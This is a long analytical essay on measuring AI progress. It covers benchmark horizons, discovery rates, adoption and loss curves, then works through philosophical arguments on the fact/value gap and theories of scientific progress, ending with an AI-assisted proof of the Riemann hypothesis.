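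The political writer Richard Hanania took Naam's side in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, a reply to a critic who writes as Mouthy Infidel. The critic had argued that METR's horizon, the Epoch index and a test called RE-Bench all show exponential growth, and that this suggests transformative AI is close. Naam's data weaken that inference because they show that a horizon measured on one set of tasks can't be carried over to another, but they don't show that METR's measurements are wrong. A model could well finish a nine-hour task from METR's collection and fail a 16-minute one at OpenAI if the shorter task depends on something nobody wrote down.

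An average over all research tasks also hides large differences between them. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* lists OpenAI's success rates by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 58% of analytical tasks, 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, and 25% of tasks on the software that runs finished models.

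### How reliable does an agent have to be?

An 80% success rate is a strict requirement for an agent whose work somebody will check anyway. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and an agent gets it right 46% of the time. If checking takes 20 minutes and the researcher redoes the failures by hand, the task takes an average of 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes, of the researcher's time, which saves about a third. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to 217 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. Agents therefore tend to help less with work that is hard to check.

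OpenAI's researchers behave as if they are mostly in the first situation. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. It also asked researchers in a survey what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The survey answers are hypothetical and come from employees of the company that sells the agents, and researchers may use more AI because they don't pay list prices. But the results suggest that agents with a 16-minute horizon at 80% success can be very useful.

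People still direct much of the work. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also cautions that counts of code and experiments, though easy to collect, are hard to interpret, because once agents speed up the easy parts of research, the overall pace depends on the parts they can't do.

### Have discoveries accelerated?

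One way to avoid the problem of choosing tasks is to count real-world results. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush checked whether the rate of discovery in software vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithms changed around January 2026, regardless of whether AI or a person got the credit.

Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, show by far the clearest change:

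| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, by date |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

On cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used networking tools, most of the extra reports show some sign of AI involvement. At Microsoft only 1.3% do, though many finders may not have mentioned it. Severe flaws have increased less than minor ones. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more recorded vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so the number exploited may still catch up. If it doesn't, a large increase in discoveries will have had little effect on the number of attacks, which could mean that defenders fixed the flaws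 in time or that few of the flaws mattered.

METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics but had trouble measuring it. Researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July 2026, up from 377 in January, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers up to June did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and that the number of papers had grown fastest in AI itself. METR therefore checked lists of famous open problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could solve any of them. By mid-August, AI had helped solve three, including the Jacobian conjecture. Cunningham and Rush consider this weak evidence of acceleration.

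The third group covers improvements in efficiency, where METR found no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. In a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI systems made five contributions, but these account for a fairly small share of the total speed-up. Cunningham and Rush call this somewhat puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple, cheap AI method beat the best known results on several optimisation problems.

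Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may simply be spending far more on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. If spending is the main explanation, the pattern reflects what people chose to work on more than what AI can do. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, which a study of public records can't detect. Cunningham and Rush also warn that AI agents collected and analysed the data, so some mistakes probably remain.

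### Ability and impact

Bengio and colleagues cite GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, as an example of a model that improved as scaling laws predicted but that its developer soon discontinued. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5's loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, a much later model. But developers had to pay $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, it said the newer GPT-4.1 was similar or better for many purposes and much cheaper and faster.

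The improvement in GPT-4.5 was real, but few customers needed it enough to pay for it. A loss curve doesn't include a model's price or the other models a customer could buy.

Some researchers think this is normal. In December 2024 the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor called the connection between better capabilities and AI's social or economic impact "extremely weak". They argued that the limits on that impact are how fast companies develop products and how fast people adopt them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect even very capable AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations have to change how they work.

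Adoption has been faster than that might suggest, though uneven. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and Bengio and colleagues say that AI has spread faster than the personal computer. In some countries over half the population uses it, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. But a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, so these figures show how widely AI is used but very little about how much work it does.

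The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with the strong version of the claim. Adoption doesn't affect its results, because the agents receive the projects whether or not any client would have hired them. They failed 97.5% of the projects in 2025 because they couldn't do the work, and agents can now do much more of it. OpenAI's own researchers are a similar case. They had access to coding agents at the start of 2026, yet the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher's use had passed $600 a day, and by October it had quadrupled from there. Better tools and more computing power must have contributed, but it looks as though many people were waiting for agents that were good enough.

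Narayanan and colleagues may still be right about most workplaces. An AI company has staff who understand the models, few rules against using them and a strong interest in making them work. In a hospital, patient records must be protected and someone is liable for mistakes. The hospital might take years to approve a model that could do its paperwork perfectly, and meanwhile test scores would keep rising without any effect on patients.

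### The client's standard

When a client pays for work and is happy with it, that is better evidence of value than a test score, because the client had a use for the work and could have spent the money on something else. The Remote Labor Index comes close to this test, but its evaluators only judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and nobody pays the agent. Even payment would be imperfect evidence, since a client may accept a program that fails a year later or an advertisement that sells nothing.

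Agents did relatively well on advertisements and logos even in 2025. A shop that gets a good logo for a few dollars is better off by its own standard, and a researcher could reasonably count that as useful work. But if all its competitors get equally good logos, the shops may not gain any customers, even though each was right to accept the work. Client satisfaction also doesn't reflect the effect on the designers who used to get those commissions.

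## Whether facts about a trend can support a judgment of value

A shop owner who got a cheap logo and a designer who lost the commission can agree on every fact about the sale and still disagree about whether it was a change for the better. Better measurements wouldn't settle the matter. The same difficulty affects the curves of compute, loss and test scores, and philosophers have a well-known argument for why:

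1. The curves describe what happened, such as how much compute developers used and how far the loss fell.
2. To call a change progress is partly to evaluate it, because it means that the later state is better.
3. No evaluative conclusion follows from descriptive premises alone.
4. So the curves alone do not show that AI is progressing.

A person can accept all this and still believe AI is progressing, as long as they admit to relying on something besides the curves.

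### "Is" and "ought"

The claim that values don't follow from facts alone goes back to the philosopher David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume complained that writers on morality would reason in the ordinary way about God or human affairs, then suddenly switch to claims about what "ought" or "ought not" to be. He wanted them to explain "how this new relation can be a deduction from others, which are entirely different".

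A writer on AI can make the same jump by reporting for several pages that compute rose and loss fell, and then concluding that companies ought to keep scaling. The jump is even easier to miss if the writer uses an evaluative word like "advanced" that can pass for a description.

Just before this passage, Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. The reader will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no further fact that constitutes the vice until they notice their own feeling of disapproval. Someone who examines OpenAI's record the same way will find a series of falling log-perplexities, but no entry for how good the fall was.

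People who believe in objective moral facts can accept Hume's point about "is" and "ought", even though Hume himself concluded that moral judgments come from feeling, not reason. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, notes that the point is largely independent of Hume's theory of feeling. The rationalist Ralph Cudworth had made the same point earlier, and Thomas Reid, who thought that moral judgments state facts, readily accepted it.

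### Moore's open question

One could avoid the problem by defining a better model as one with a lower loss. The judgment of value would then follow from the measurement by definition. Barak's "if it's smaller then the model is better" could be read as such a definition.

In the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected to definitions of this sort. Suppose someone defines "good" as "what we desire to desire". People can still meaningfully ask whether it is good to desire to desire a particular thing. Similarly, a person who wonders whether pleasure is good isn't wondering whether pleasure is pleasant. Moore thought that every definition of "good" would leave such a question open, and concluded that "good" can't be defined.

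"Better" and "has a lower loss" don't mean the same thing. If they did, asking whether the model with the lower loss is better would be as silly as asking whether it has a lower loss. But it is a sensible question, and Pachocki and Kaplan have given rather different answers to it.

Moore also criticised the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who tried to show that pleasure increases as life increases. Moore considered this useless for ethics unless "good" meant something different from both pleasure and life. He compared it to proving that an orange is yellow by showing that it always comes wrapped in paper. Much of the evidence about AI resembles Spencer's. Loss falls as compute rises, index scores tend to rise as loss falls, and models with higher scores complete more freelance projects. These links are worth knowing, but a person who didn't value any of the things they connect could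 accept them all and still have no reason to think the trends are good.

Moore's argument doesn't rule out that goodness is some measurable property, just as people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O even though it was. The words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Pigden raises this possibility against Moore, but says a claim identifying a moral property with a natural one can itself count as a moral premise. If somebody discovered that being a better model simply is having a lower loss, an argument from loss figures to a judgment of value would still need that discovery as a premise, because the figures don't include it.

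### Prior's tea-drinkers

Hume's rule also has a problem with ordinary logic. In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior pointed out that this argument is valid:

Tea-drinking is common in England. Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The conclusion follows because "either A or B" is true whenever A is true. Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, presents the result as a dilemma, with an evaluative conclusion following from descriptive premises whether or not the either-or sentence is itself evaluative. If it is, Prior has derived it from a plain fact. If it isn't, Prior can combine it with another descriptive statement, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, to derive that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly evaluative.

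By the same logic, "loss has fallen" entails "either loss has fallen or AI is a blessing", but this wouldn't persuade anyone that AI is a blessing. Pigden explained why in a 1989 paper, where he proved a version of Hume's rule that allows for such cases. Under this version, if a moral word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, any other word of the same grammatical type could replace it and the argument would still be valid. Here, for example, "a hedgehog" could replace "a blessing".

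Pigden's version works only if "ought" isn't a logical word like "not" or "all", which some logicians dispute. Russell's version doesn't need that assumption. She calls a sentence descriptive if its truth doesn't depend on which possible worlds count as ideal, and normative if it does. Descriptive premises can then entail a normative sentence only if their truth guarantees that the sentence is true whichever worlds count as ideal. That exception covers the tea-drinkers example. Vranas (2010) objected to an earlier version in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, arguing that "A is necessary" is descriptive but entails "A is obligatory". According to Pigden, the book resolves the technical problems that he and others found.

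Another of Prior's examples is more useful for thinking about trends. Undertakers are church officers, so *if* church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. Similarly, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, so *if* a lower loss makes a model better, GPT-4.5 is better than GPT-4o. Facts alone establish this conditional, which is worth knowing, but they don't establish that a lower loss makes a model better.

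Russell proved Hume's rule together with several others like it, including the rule that no claim about the future follows from claims about the past and present alone. A chart of falling loss therefore doesn't entail that the loss will keep falling or that the fall is good. Nobody infers from this that forecasts are neither true nor false, and Pigden warns that Hume's rule gives no support to the same conclusion about value judgments. In practice, though, anybody can check a forecast by waiting, while it is much harder to say what would count as checking whether a lower loss is good.

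### Good knives and good predictors

Some philosophers think the argument goes wrong earlier, by treating "good" as if its meaning were independent of the noun it describes. Peter Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, contrasted "red car" with "good car". If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. But nobody could learn that something is a good car by combining one report that it is good with another that it is a car.

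What counts as "good", like what counts as "big", depends on the noun it describes. A big flea, for example, isn't a big animal. Geach called such adjectives *attributive*. Someone who knows what knives are for also knows roughly what makes a knife good, and can judge one without wanting it. Similarly, calling someone a good burglar describes their skill without recommending burglary.

Philippa Foot likewise rejected the idea that "good" contains a separate evaluative ingredient that a speaker can attach to anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, she held that public criteria govern the use of moral terms, and that individual speakers can't set those criteria as they please. By the same reasoning, someone who called a model a good predictor because they liked its name would be misusing the words.

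If Geach and Foot are right, some conclusions containing "better" follow from the curves. Loss measures how well a predictor does its job, so OpenAI's newer models are better predictors of its code. A defender of Hume's rule could answer that "better predictor" is only a description. Either way, the loss figures support the conclusion, and it would be wrong to claim that measurements never show improvement.

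These figures can't show that building a better predictor was a good idea. In *Scientific Progress: Normative, but Aimless*, Dellsén observes that sharpening a knife improves it, at least for cutting. Whether it was good to sharpen it depends on who will use the knife, and for what. Geach similarly points out that although a tennis stroke is a human act, a good tennis stroke need not be a good human act.

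Dellsén calls progress measured by an activity's own aim *internal-aim progress*. In that sense, an opponent of Russia's invasion of Ukraine can say that the Russian army has made progress. A developer that aims to lower its model's loss and succeeds has also made internal-aim progress, whether or not anybody should want the result.

Which model is better can also depend on the noun that follows "better". GPT-4.5 is a better predictor of OpenAI's code than o3, while o3 is a better solver of the problems in Anthropic's index. "Better model" doesn't specify a task, so people can easily show that a model is better at one task and then repeat the claim as if it held for all of them.

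Some nouns, such as Geach's example "event", supply no standard for calling something good or bad. Caesar's murder was bad for him as a living creature but good for him as someone who wanted people to worship him as a god, and his killers may have acted well or badly. Geach thought it senseless to ask whether the murder was simply a good or bad event. If he is right, we can't say whether the arrival of powerful AI is good without specifying for whom, or as what.

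This may go too far. It seems sensible to call a nuclear missile excellent as a missile and its existence a bad thing. But even people who accept such statements don't get the standard for "bad" from the word "thing".

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The argument also assumes that people can separate descriptions from evaluations. Some concepts, such as courage and brutality, seem to both describe and evaluate, and Bernard Williams called these *thick concepts*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he described them as "guided by the world", because whether they apply depends on the facts, and "action-guiding", because they typically indicate reasons to do something.

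Hilary Putnam argued that a word like "cruel" can't be split into a neutral description and an attitude, because nobody can state the neutral part without using "cruel" or a synonym. First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy* gives "causing deep suffering" as an example of a failed attempt. Early doctors and dentists caused a lot of suffering without being cruel, and "deep" is itself partly evaluative.

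Some data on AI contain words like these. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, for example, faulted many of the agents' results for "poor quality". The philosopher John McDowell argued that an outsider who didn't grasp the point of calling people "chaste" couldn't predict how those who use the word would apply it to new cases. An evaluator with no idea what clients want from a brochure would probably have the same trouble with "poor quality".

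So Williams and Putnam have a good case that not every curve is purely descriptive. This is less of a problem for the conclusion than it might seem, because an evaluation already in the data is one of the premises, and a reader with a different idea of quality can reject it. Compute curves contain hardly any such evaluation.

Foot attacked Hume's rule more directly. She argued that if an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it would be inconsistent to deny that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. The facts alone would then commit people to an evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives a common reply. By the same reasoning, an overt sexual display is lewd and therefore bad in some way, yet many people can agree that the display took place and see nothing wrong with it, and they use the word "lewd" only in quotation marks,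 if at all.

"Progress" may work in the same way. An opponent of larger models might use the word only in scare quotes. Foot's answer was that refusing to call a dried plum a prune doesn't stop it from being one. Whether that answer helps depends on whether the evaluation is part of the word's meaning or only something speakers usually convey by using it, which philosophers still dispute.

### The missing premise

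Pigden gives a simple example of how to repair an inference from fact to value. "I ought to do X" doesn't follow from "God commands that I do X". It does follow if one adds "If God commands that I do X, then I ought to do X". An added premise of this kind is a *bridging premise*, a value claim that connects the fact to the verdict. An argument about AI needs one too:

1. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best reported score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%.
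2. If AI agents become able to complete a much larger share of such projects, that is a change for the better.
3. So there was a change for the better over those 13 months.

This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject the figures, doubt that they reflect what agents can do, or reject the bridging premise. As the measurements improve, the first two objections become harder to defend, and the dispute shifts to the bridging premise.

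The bridging premise is too simple as it stands. An agent that can build a website for an honest shop can probably build one for a fraudulent shop too. A defender of the premise might therefore restrict it to honest projects, and then to cases in which the designers who lose work find something else. Each restriction makes the premise easier to accept, but also adds a fact that somebody has to check and that the index doesn't measure. The defender could instead claim only that the change is better in one respect. Almost everyone would accept that, but it wouldn't show that the change is better overall.

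A conclusion about value needs a premise about value for the same reason that a conclusion about hedgehogs needs a premise about hedgehogs. Pigden calls his result "demonstrable but unexciting". It matters for AI because people who write about rising curves often leave the value premise out.

### Two observers, one set of facts

Suppose three translators in a town together translate 300 documents a month at $40 a document, and each earns $4,000. After a translation program arrives, one translator does all the work, clients pay $15 a document, and the other two take jobs that pay $2,500 a month.

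| Each month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documents translated | 300 | 300 |
| Clients pay | $12,000 | $4,500 |
| The remaining translator earns | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| The other two earn in total | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of running the program | $0 | $500 |

Ana counts every dollar equally. Clients save $7,500 and the two former translators lose $3,000, so by her count the town is $4,500 better off, and she calls the change progress. Ben thinks a dollar lost by someone whose job has gone matters three times as much as a dollar saved by a client. He therefore counts the translators' loss as $9,000, which is $1,500 more than the clients save, and says things have got worse.

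Ana and Ben agree about every number in the table but disagree about how much weight to give lost income. The change is an improvement if that weight is below 2.5 and a loss if it is above 2.5. A more accurate count of the documents wouldn't resolve their disagreement, and neither would a chart showing that the program makes fewer mistakes than last year's.

Facts can still change Ben's mind. If the two former translators had found jobs paying $3,000, they would have lost only $2,000 between them. Ben would then subtract $6,000 from $7,500 and agree with Ana that the town was better off. So data on what happens to displaced workers is worth collecting even if nobody settles the right weight.

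### What a trend is evidence for

People rarely have a table this complete. They have indicators, such as benchmark scores, and want to know whether things are improving by a standard they already hold. A trend in those indicators can be evidence, even though it doesn't entail the answer.

Suppose a company's owner would call a new model better if it made fewer mistakes in the company's accounts, and at first she thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. Then she learns that the model scored higher than the old one on a general benchmark. Suppose that scores rise this much for 80% of new models that are better at accounts and for 40% of those that aren't. Out of 100 new models, 50 would be better at accounts, and 40 of those would score this much higher. Of the other 50, 20 would too. The chance that her model is better is therefore 40 out of 60, or about 67%.

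There would be no 67% without the owner's standard, which specifies what the model was supposed to be better at. A different standard can reverse the judgment of the same news. For example, if higher scores make it more likely that programs will replace translators on the terms in the table, they are good news to Ana and bad news to Ben.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how the score rose. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually summarised as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart was writing in the 1970s about monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to break down once governments tried to use them for control. Targeting a score can make it a worse measure because there are usually several ways to raise it, some of which don't improve the thing it was supposed to indicate. Those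 ways may not matter much if nobody is trying to raise the score, but people look for them once money or prestige depends on it.

If developers began to train their models specifically for the owner's benchmark, the score might rise in 96% of cases where the model is better at accounts and in 90% of cases where it isn't. Out of 100 models, half of them better at accounts, 48 of the better models and 45 of the others would have the higher score. The chance that hers is better would be 48 out of 93, or about 52%, which is barely above the 50% she started with, even though the scores look more impressive than before.

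When developers try to raise a score, its value as evidence depends on how hard it is to raise without improving what it indicates. A developer that tries to produce as many machine-checked proofs as possible still has to produce valid proofs, though it may choose trivial theorems. Compute is much easier to raise without such improvement, since a company can just spend more money.

A limit can distort a measure as easily as a target can. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit of the kind Pachocki has proposed by putting its effort into reinforcement learning instead of lowering its loss further. Its models could then become much more capable while their loss barely changed, as OpenAI's did between GPT-4o and o3, and a regulator who tracked only the loss would miss the change in capability.

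## What philosophers have taken progress to consist in

A bridging premise needs a standard of progress. Hardly anyone doubts that science has progressed, but philosophers of science have argued for decades about what that progress consists in. Dellsén's *The Noetic Approach* gives the example of five successive models of the atom. John Dalton took atoms to be indivisible, J. J. Thomson put electrons inside them, Ernest Rutherford added a nucleus, Niels Bohr placed the electrons at fixed distances from it, and Erwin Schrödinger left an electron's position undefined until somebody observes it. Only the last model is close to accurate, yet each one improved on its predecessor. Philosophers have several explanations of why these changes count as improvements, and most of the explanations can be tried out on AI.

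### Getting closer to an aim

One popular answer is that progress means getting closer to an aim. Larry Laudan thought that progress made no sense without a goal, and Alexander Bird reasons that if science aims at knowledge, it progresses by accumulating knowledge. Hong Hui Choi's *Progress in Science* (2026) illustrates the appeal of this view with a chocolate cake. A baker who melts the chocolate and whips the egg whites is making progress, while one who freezes the chocolate and scrambles the egg whites changes the ingredients just as much but ends up with a mess. Without the aim of making a cake, nobody could say which changes were progress.

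By this standard, a developer that aims for lower loss makes progress whenever its loss falls. If that was OpenAI's aim, it progressed quickly in 2026 but hardly at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. If its aim was instead to build models that could finish longer tasks, it made a lot of progress in the years when its loss barely fell. We can judge OpenAI's progress once we know its aim, but the loss curve doesn't show what that aim was.

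It isn't obvious whose aim should count. A scientist may want to publish in *Nature*, win a Nobel Prize or get a pay rise, but science doesn't progress just because she succeeds. The aim has to belong to science as a community or institution, but Dellsén doubts that science has any aim beyond those of individual scientists. A company is an easier case because its managers can set a goal, but AI research as a whole includes rival companies, universities and armies.

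Dellsén's main objection would apply even if science did have an aim. Suppose a man wants to ruin his health, so he smokes, eats badly and avoids exercise. A worried friend hides his cigarettes, brings him good food and takes him for walks, and the man gets healthier. It would be natural to say that he has made progress with his health, although he is further from what he wanted. If he had got sicker, it would be absurd to call that progress, except in the limited sense of progress towards his own aim.

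Dellsén also imagines a science that adopts the aim of making most of humanity obey a supposedly superior few. Its members achieve this by publishing fraudulent papers claiming that everyone else is inferior. They have made internal-aim progress, but it wasn't worth making, let alone funding with public money. Dellsén takes this to refute the internal-aim account, because the point of asking what scientific progress is must be to work out which research is worth doing and funding.

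Someone might reply that an enterprise with such an aim would be propaganda and no longer a science. Dellsén answers that anyone who says this concedes most of his point. If people have to judge an aim before they can tell whether reaching it is scientific progress, then the aim alone doesn't determine whether it is. The same reply can't be made about AI, because a model that a gang has trained to write more convincing scam messages is still AI, and the gang gets closer to its aim each time the messages improve.

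### Aims worth having

Choi thinks this is a reason to be choosier about aims, not to give them up. Choi defines progress as achieving good aims or getting closer to them, and regress as achieving bad ones, so the man who ruins his health and the gang are both regressing. Achieving trivial aims doesn't count as progress either. From 1975 to 1988, the American senator William Proxmire gave out a "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful federal spending, often to scientific projects. Choi can accept that some scientific aims aren't worth achieving without agreeing with Proxmire about any particular project.

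Choi also wants philosophers to stop asking which aims are truly scientific. Academic researchers mostly want knowledge or understanding, companies want profit, doctors want treatments that work, and armies want weapons. No single aim covers all of them, so Choi prefers to speak of "progress in science" instead of "scientific progress", and to ask whether each aim is good.

This seems to be the right question, but Choi leaves it open, so someone who asks it about OpenAI's curve still needs a premise linking the curve to progress.

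Choi's view also has difficulty with improvements that nobody aimed at. Nobody designed GPT-3 specifically to add three-digit numbers, for example. Choi could say that this ability was progress because it served a good aim that people have, such as getting sums right. But an aim that guided nobody's work is hard to tell apart from a standard for judging the result. Choi's view would then be close to that of Insa Lawler, who holds that progress needs no aims, only criteria for measuring improvement.

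In 1993, Philip Kitcher assumed that inquiry has goals that everybody shares or ought to share. He later asked how anyone could weigh the gains against the losses when a development advances some of these goals and sets back others. He now prefers local aims, and gives the example of a pianist who smooths out her uneven trills and learns to understand the structure of the pieces she plays. She is getting better, but not by approaching a perfect performance specified in advance. Kitcher thinks that the sciences likewise progress by answering significant questions, and that questions are significant because of the difficulties of particular people in particular places.

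On this view, people can judge AI progress without agreeing on a destination such as human-level intelligence. If a clinic can't keep up with its paperwork, a program that lets its doctors go home on time is progress. A lower loss doesn't count as progress by itself, since a log-perplexity of 0.99 was a problem only for developers. However, Kitcher's difficulty of weighing gains against losses returns whenever a solution for one group creates a problem for another. For example, cheap translation solved the clients' problem but created one for two translators.

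### What would AI's aim be?

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, argued around 2018 that the field has never had a single measure of success. In Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, he compares AI to a wolpertinger, an imaginary animal stitched together from parts of real ones. It has borrowed its criteria from six other activities:

| Activity | What counts as success |
|---|---|
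| Science | New truths and broader explanations |
| Engineering | Practical solutions to well-understood problems, within limits such as cost and safety |
| Mathematics | Proofs of interesting results that show why they hold |
| Philosophy | Convincing arguments about interesting questions, such as how a physical thing can have beliefs |
| Design | Something useful that also makes people say "cool" |
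| Spectacle | An exciting demonstration that moves people to act |

Chapman calls these criteria incommensurable, meaning that there is no common unit for trading one off against another. Suppose a new program scores 85% on a benchmark where the old one scored 80%. The program may be progress in engineering if people want that exact problem solved. Chapman wouldn't call it progress in science unless the researchers found out where the extra five points came from, which usually takes many experiments with different programs and tasks. He says the score is just a fact if there is no hypothesis to test.

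The criteria can also conflict. A proof that an algorithm eventually reaches the right answer may be excellent mathematics, but it is useless for AI if the algorithm would still be far from the answer after a trillion years on 10¹⁰⁰ chips.

Spectacle causes the most trouble because people generalise from what they see. Chapman imagines a 1950s advertisement for an automatic dishwasher that shows dirty plates, then cuts to clean ones. A viewer who had never seen a dishwasher might picture a robot with two arms and expect it to make the beds as well.

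Chapman doubted that the machine learning of his time would lead to anything very general. That doubt now looks mistaken, but his list has held up much better. OpenAI's fall in loss since February 2026 looks like good engineering, but it is harder to judge as science because outsiders still don't know what caused it.

Chapman doesn't think AI could simply pick one activity and adopt its criteria. He wants researchers to give more weight to truth, understanding and interesting questions, but thinks the exact weights are a matter of judgment. If he is right, "AI is getting closer to its aim" has no definite meaning until someone says which of the six activities they have in mind.

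### A proof that nobody fully understands

Philosophers who study scientific progress usually set aside money, careers and social benefits, and ask what makes a change in scientists' ideas an improvement. Four answers dominate the debate, and AI's mathematical results of 2026 are an unusually good test of them.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and his hypothesis became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, they worked on it for about six weeks. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude supplied more and more of the argument.

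The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, specialists in Lean confirmed that it was correct. Lean doesn't check whether a file states the theorem mathematicians care about, so the specialists also confirmed that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof rested on no unproved assumptions. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the core of Lean's checker several times in different programming languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another.

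Mathematicians now have a correct proof of their most famous conjecture, but no one can explain it from beginning to end. Even Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it, and he wrote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said the written version ran to over 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and that it was 60,000.

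### More truth

Ilkka Niiniluoto, developing an idea of Karl Popper's, holds that science progresses when its theories become more *truthlike*, that is, when they capture more of the truth with less error. A false theory can be more truthlike than a true one. The claim that the Sun has nine planets is false, but it is closer to the whole truth than the true claim that the Sun has fewer than a thousand.

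Truthlikeness therefore rewards both being right and being informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula by Isaac Levi that balances the two, and Niiniluoto's own measure reduces to something very similar in the simplest cases:

score = a × information + (1 − a) × truth.

For a yes-or-no question, information is 1 for a definite answer and 0 for "I don't know". Truth is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. "I don't know" counts as correct because it amounts to "yes or no", which can't be false. The weight a on information lies between 0 and ½, and a bolder scientist chooses a higher one. If a is 0.3, "I don't know" scores 0.7, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answer scores 0.3. By this measure the proof took mathematics from 0.7 to 1, whether or not anybody understands it.

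This verdict has a logical problem, because mathematicians already accepted the axioms from which the Riemann hypothesis follows. Adding a statement that follows from what people already accept doesn't change the total content of what they accept, so it can't change how truthlike that content is. Dellsén makes this point against Niiniluoto using Isaac Newton's explanation of Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which came when scientists already accepted both the laws and the theory that explained them. The problem is far worse in mathematics, where it would mean that no theorem had ever been progress.

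Niiniluoto replies that scientists don't know all the consequences of their theories, so working one out can answer an open question. That is surely true of the Riemann hypothesis. But the reply shifts attention from how much truth the accepted theories contain to what people have found out.

### More knowledge

Bird argues that science progresses when knowledge accumulates. Knowledge requires justification as well as truth, so he doesn't count a true belief reached by luck or bad reasoning as progress.

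Bird's account fits the Riemann hypothesis well. Many mathematicians had long believed it, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* notes that many other results hold only if it is true. The proof turned belief in the hypothesis and in those other results into knowledge, without changing what most people thought. Bird can call this progress even though hardly anyone can follow the argument, since people often know things by relying on a reliable instrument.

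The best-known objection to Bird is that science can progress through false theories. Ptolemy, Copernicus and Kepler each improved on the previous account of the planets, but none of their theories was completely true, so none could strictly be knowledge. Bird answers that scientists can know that a theory is *approximately* true. Niiniluoto finds this unconvincing for a theory as wrong as Ptolemy's, which astronomers abandoned rather than refined. The dispute doesn't arise for theorems, because they are exactly true.

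Another objection, that knowledge can accumulate without being worth much, is more serious for mathematics. Dellsén gives the example of a close correlation between margarine consumption and the divorce rate in Maine from 2000 to 2009. People who learn of it know something new, but they understand neither margarine nor divorce any better. A computer could likewise prove a million theorems a day that nobody had reason to want. To distinguish these from the Riemann hypothesis, Bird would need some measure of importance besides the amount of knowledge.

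### More understanding

Dellsén's own account makes understanding the measure. Science progresses on a subject when it makes information public that enables people to understand the subject better. To understand something, in his sense, is to grasp an accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. Christiaan Huygens's formula for a pendulum is a compact example:

T ≈ 2π√(L/g).

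T is the time of one full swing, L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Someone who understands the formula knows that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, and that a heavier weight makes no difference because weight doesn't appear in the formula.

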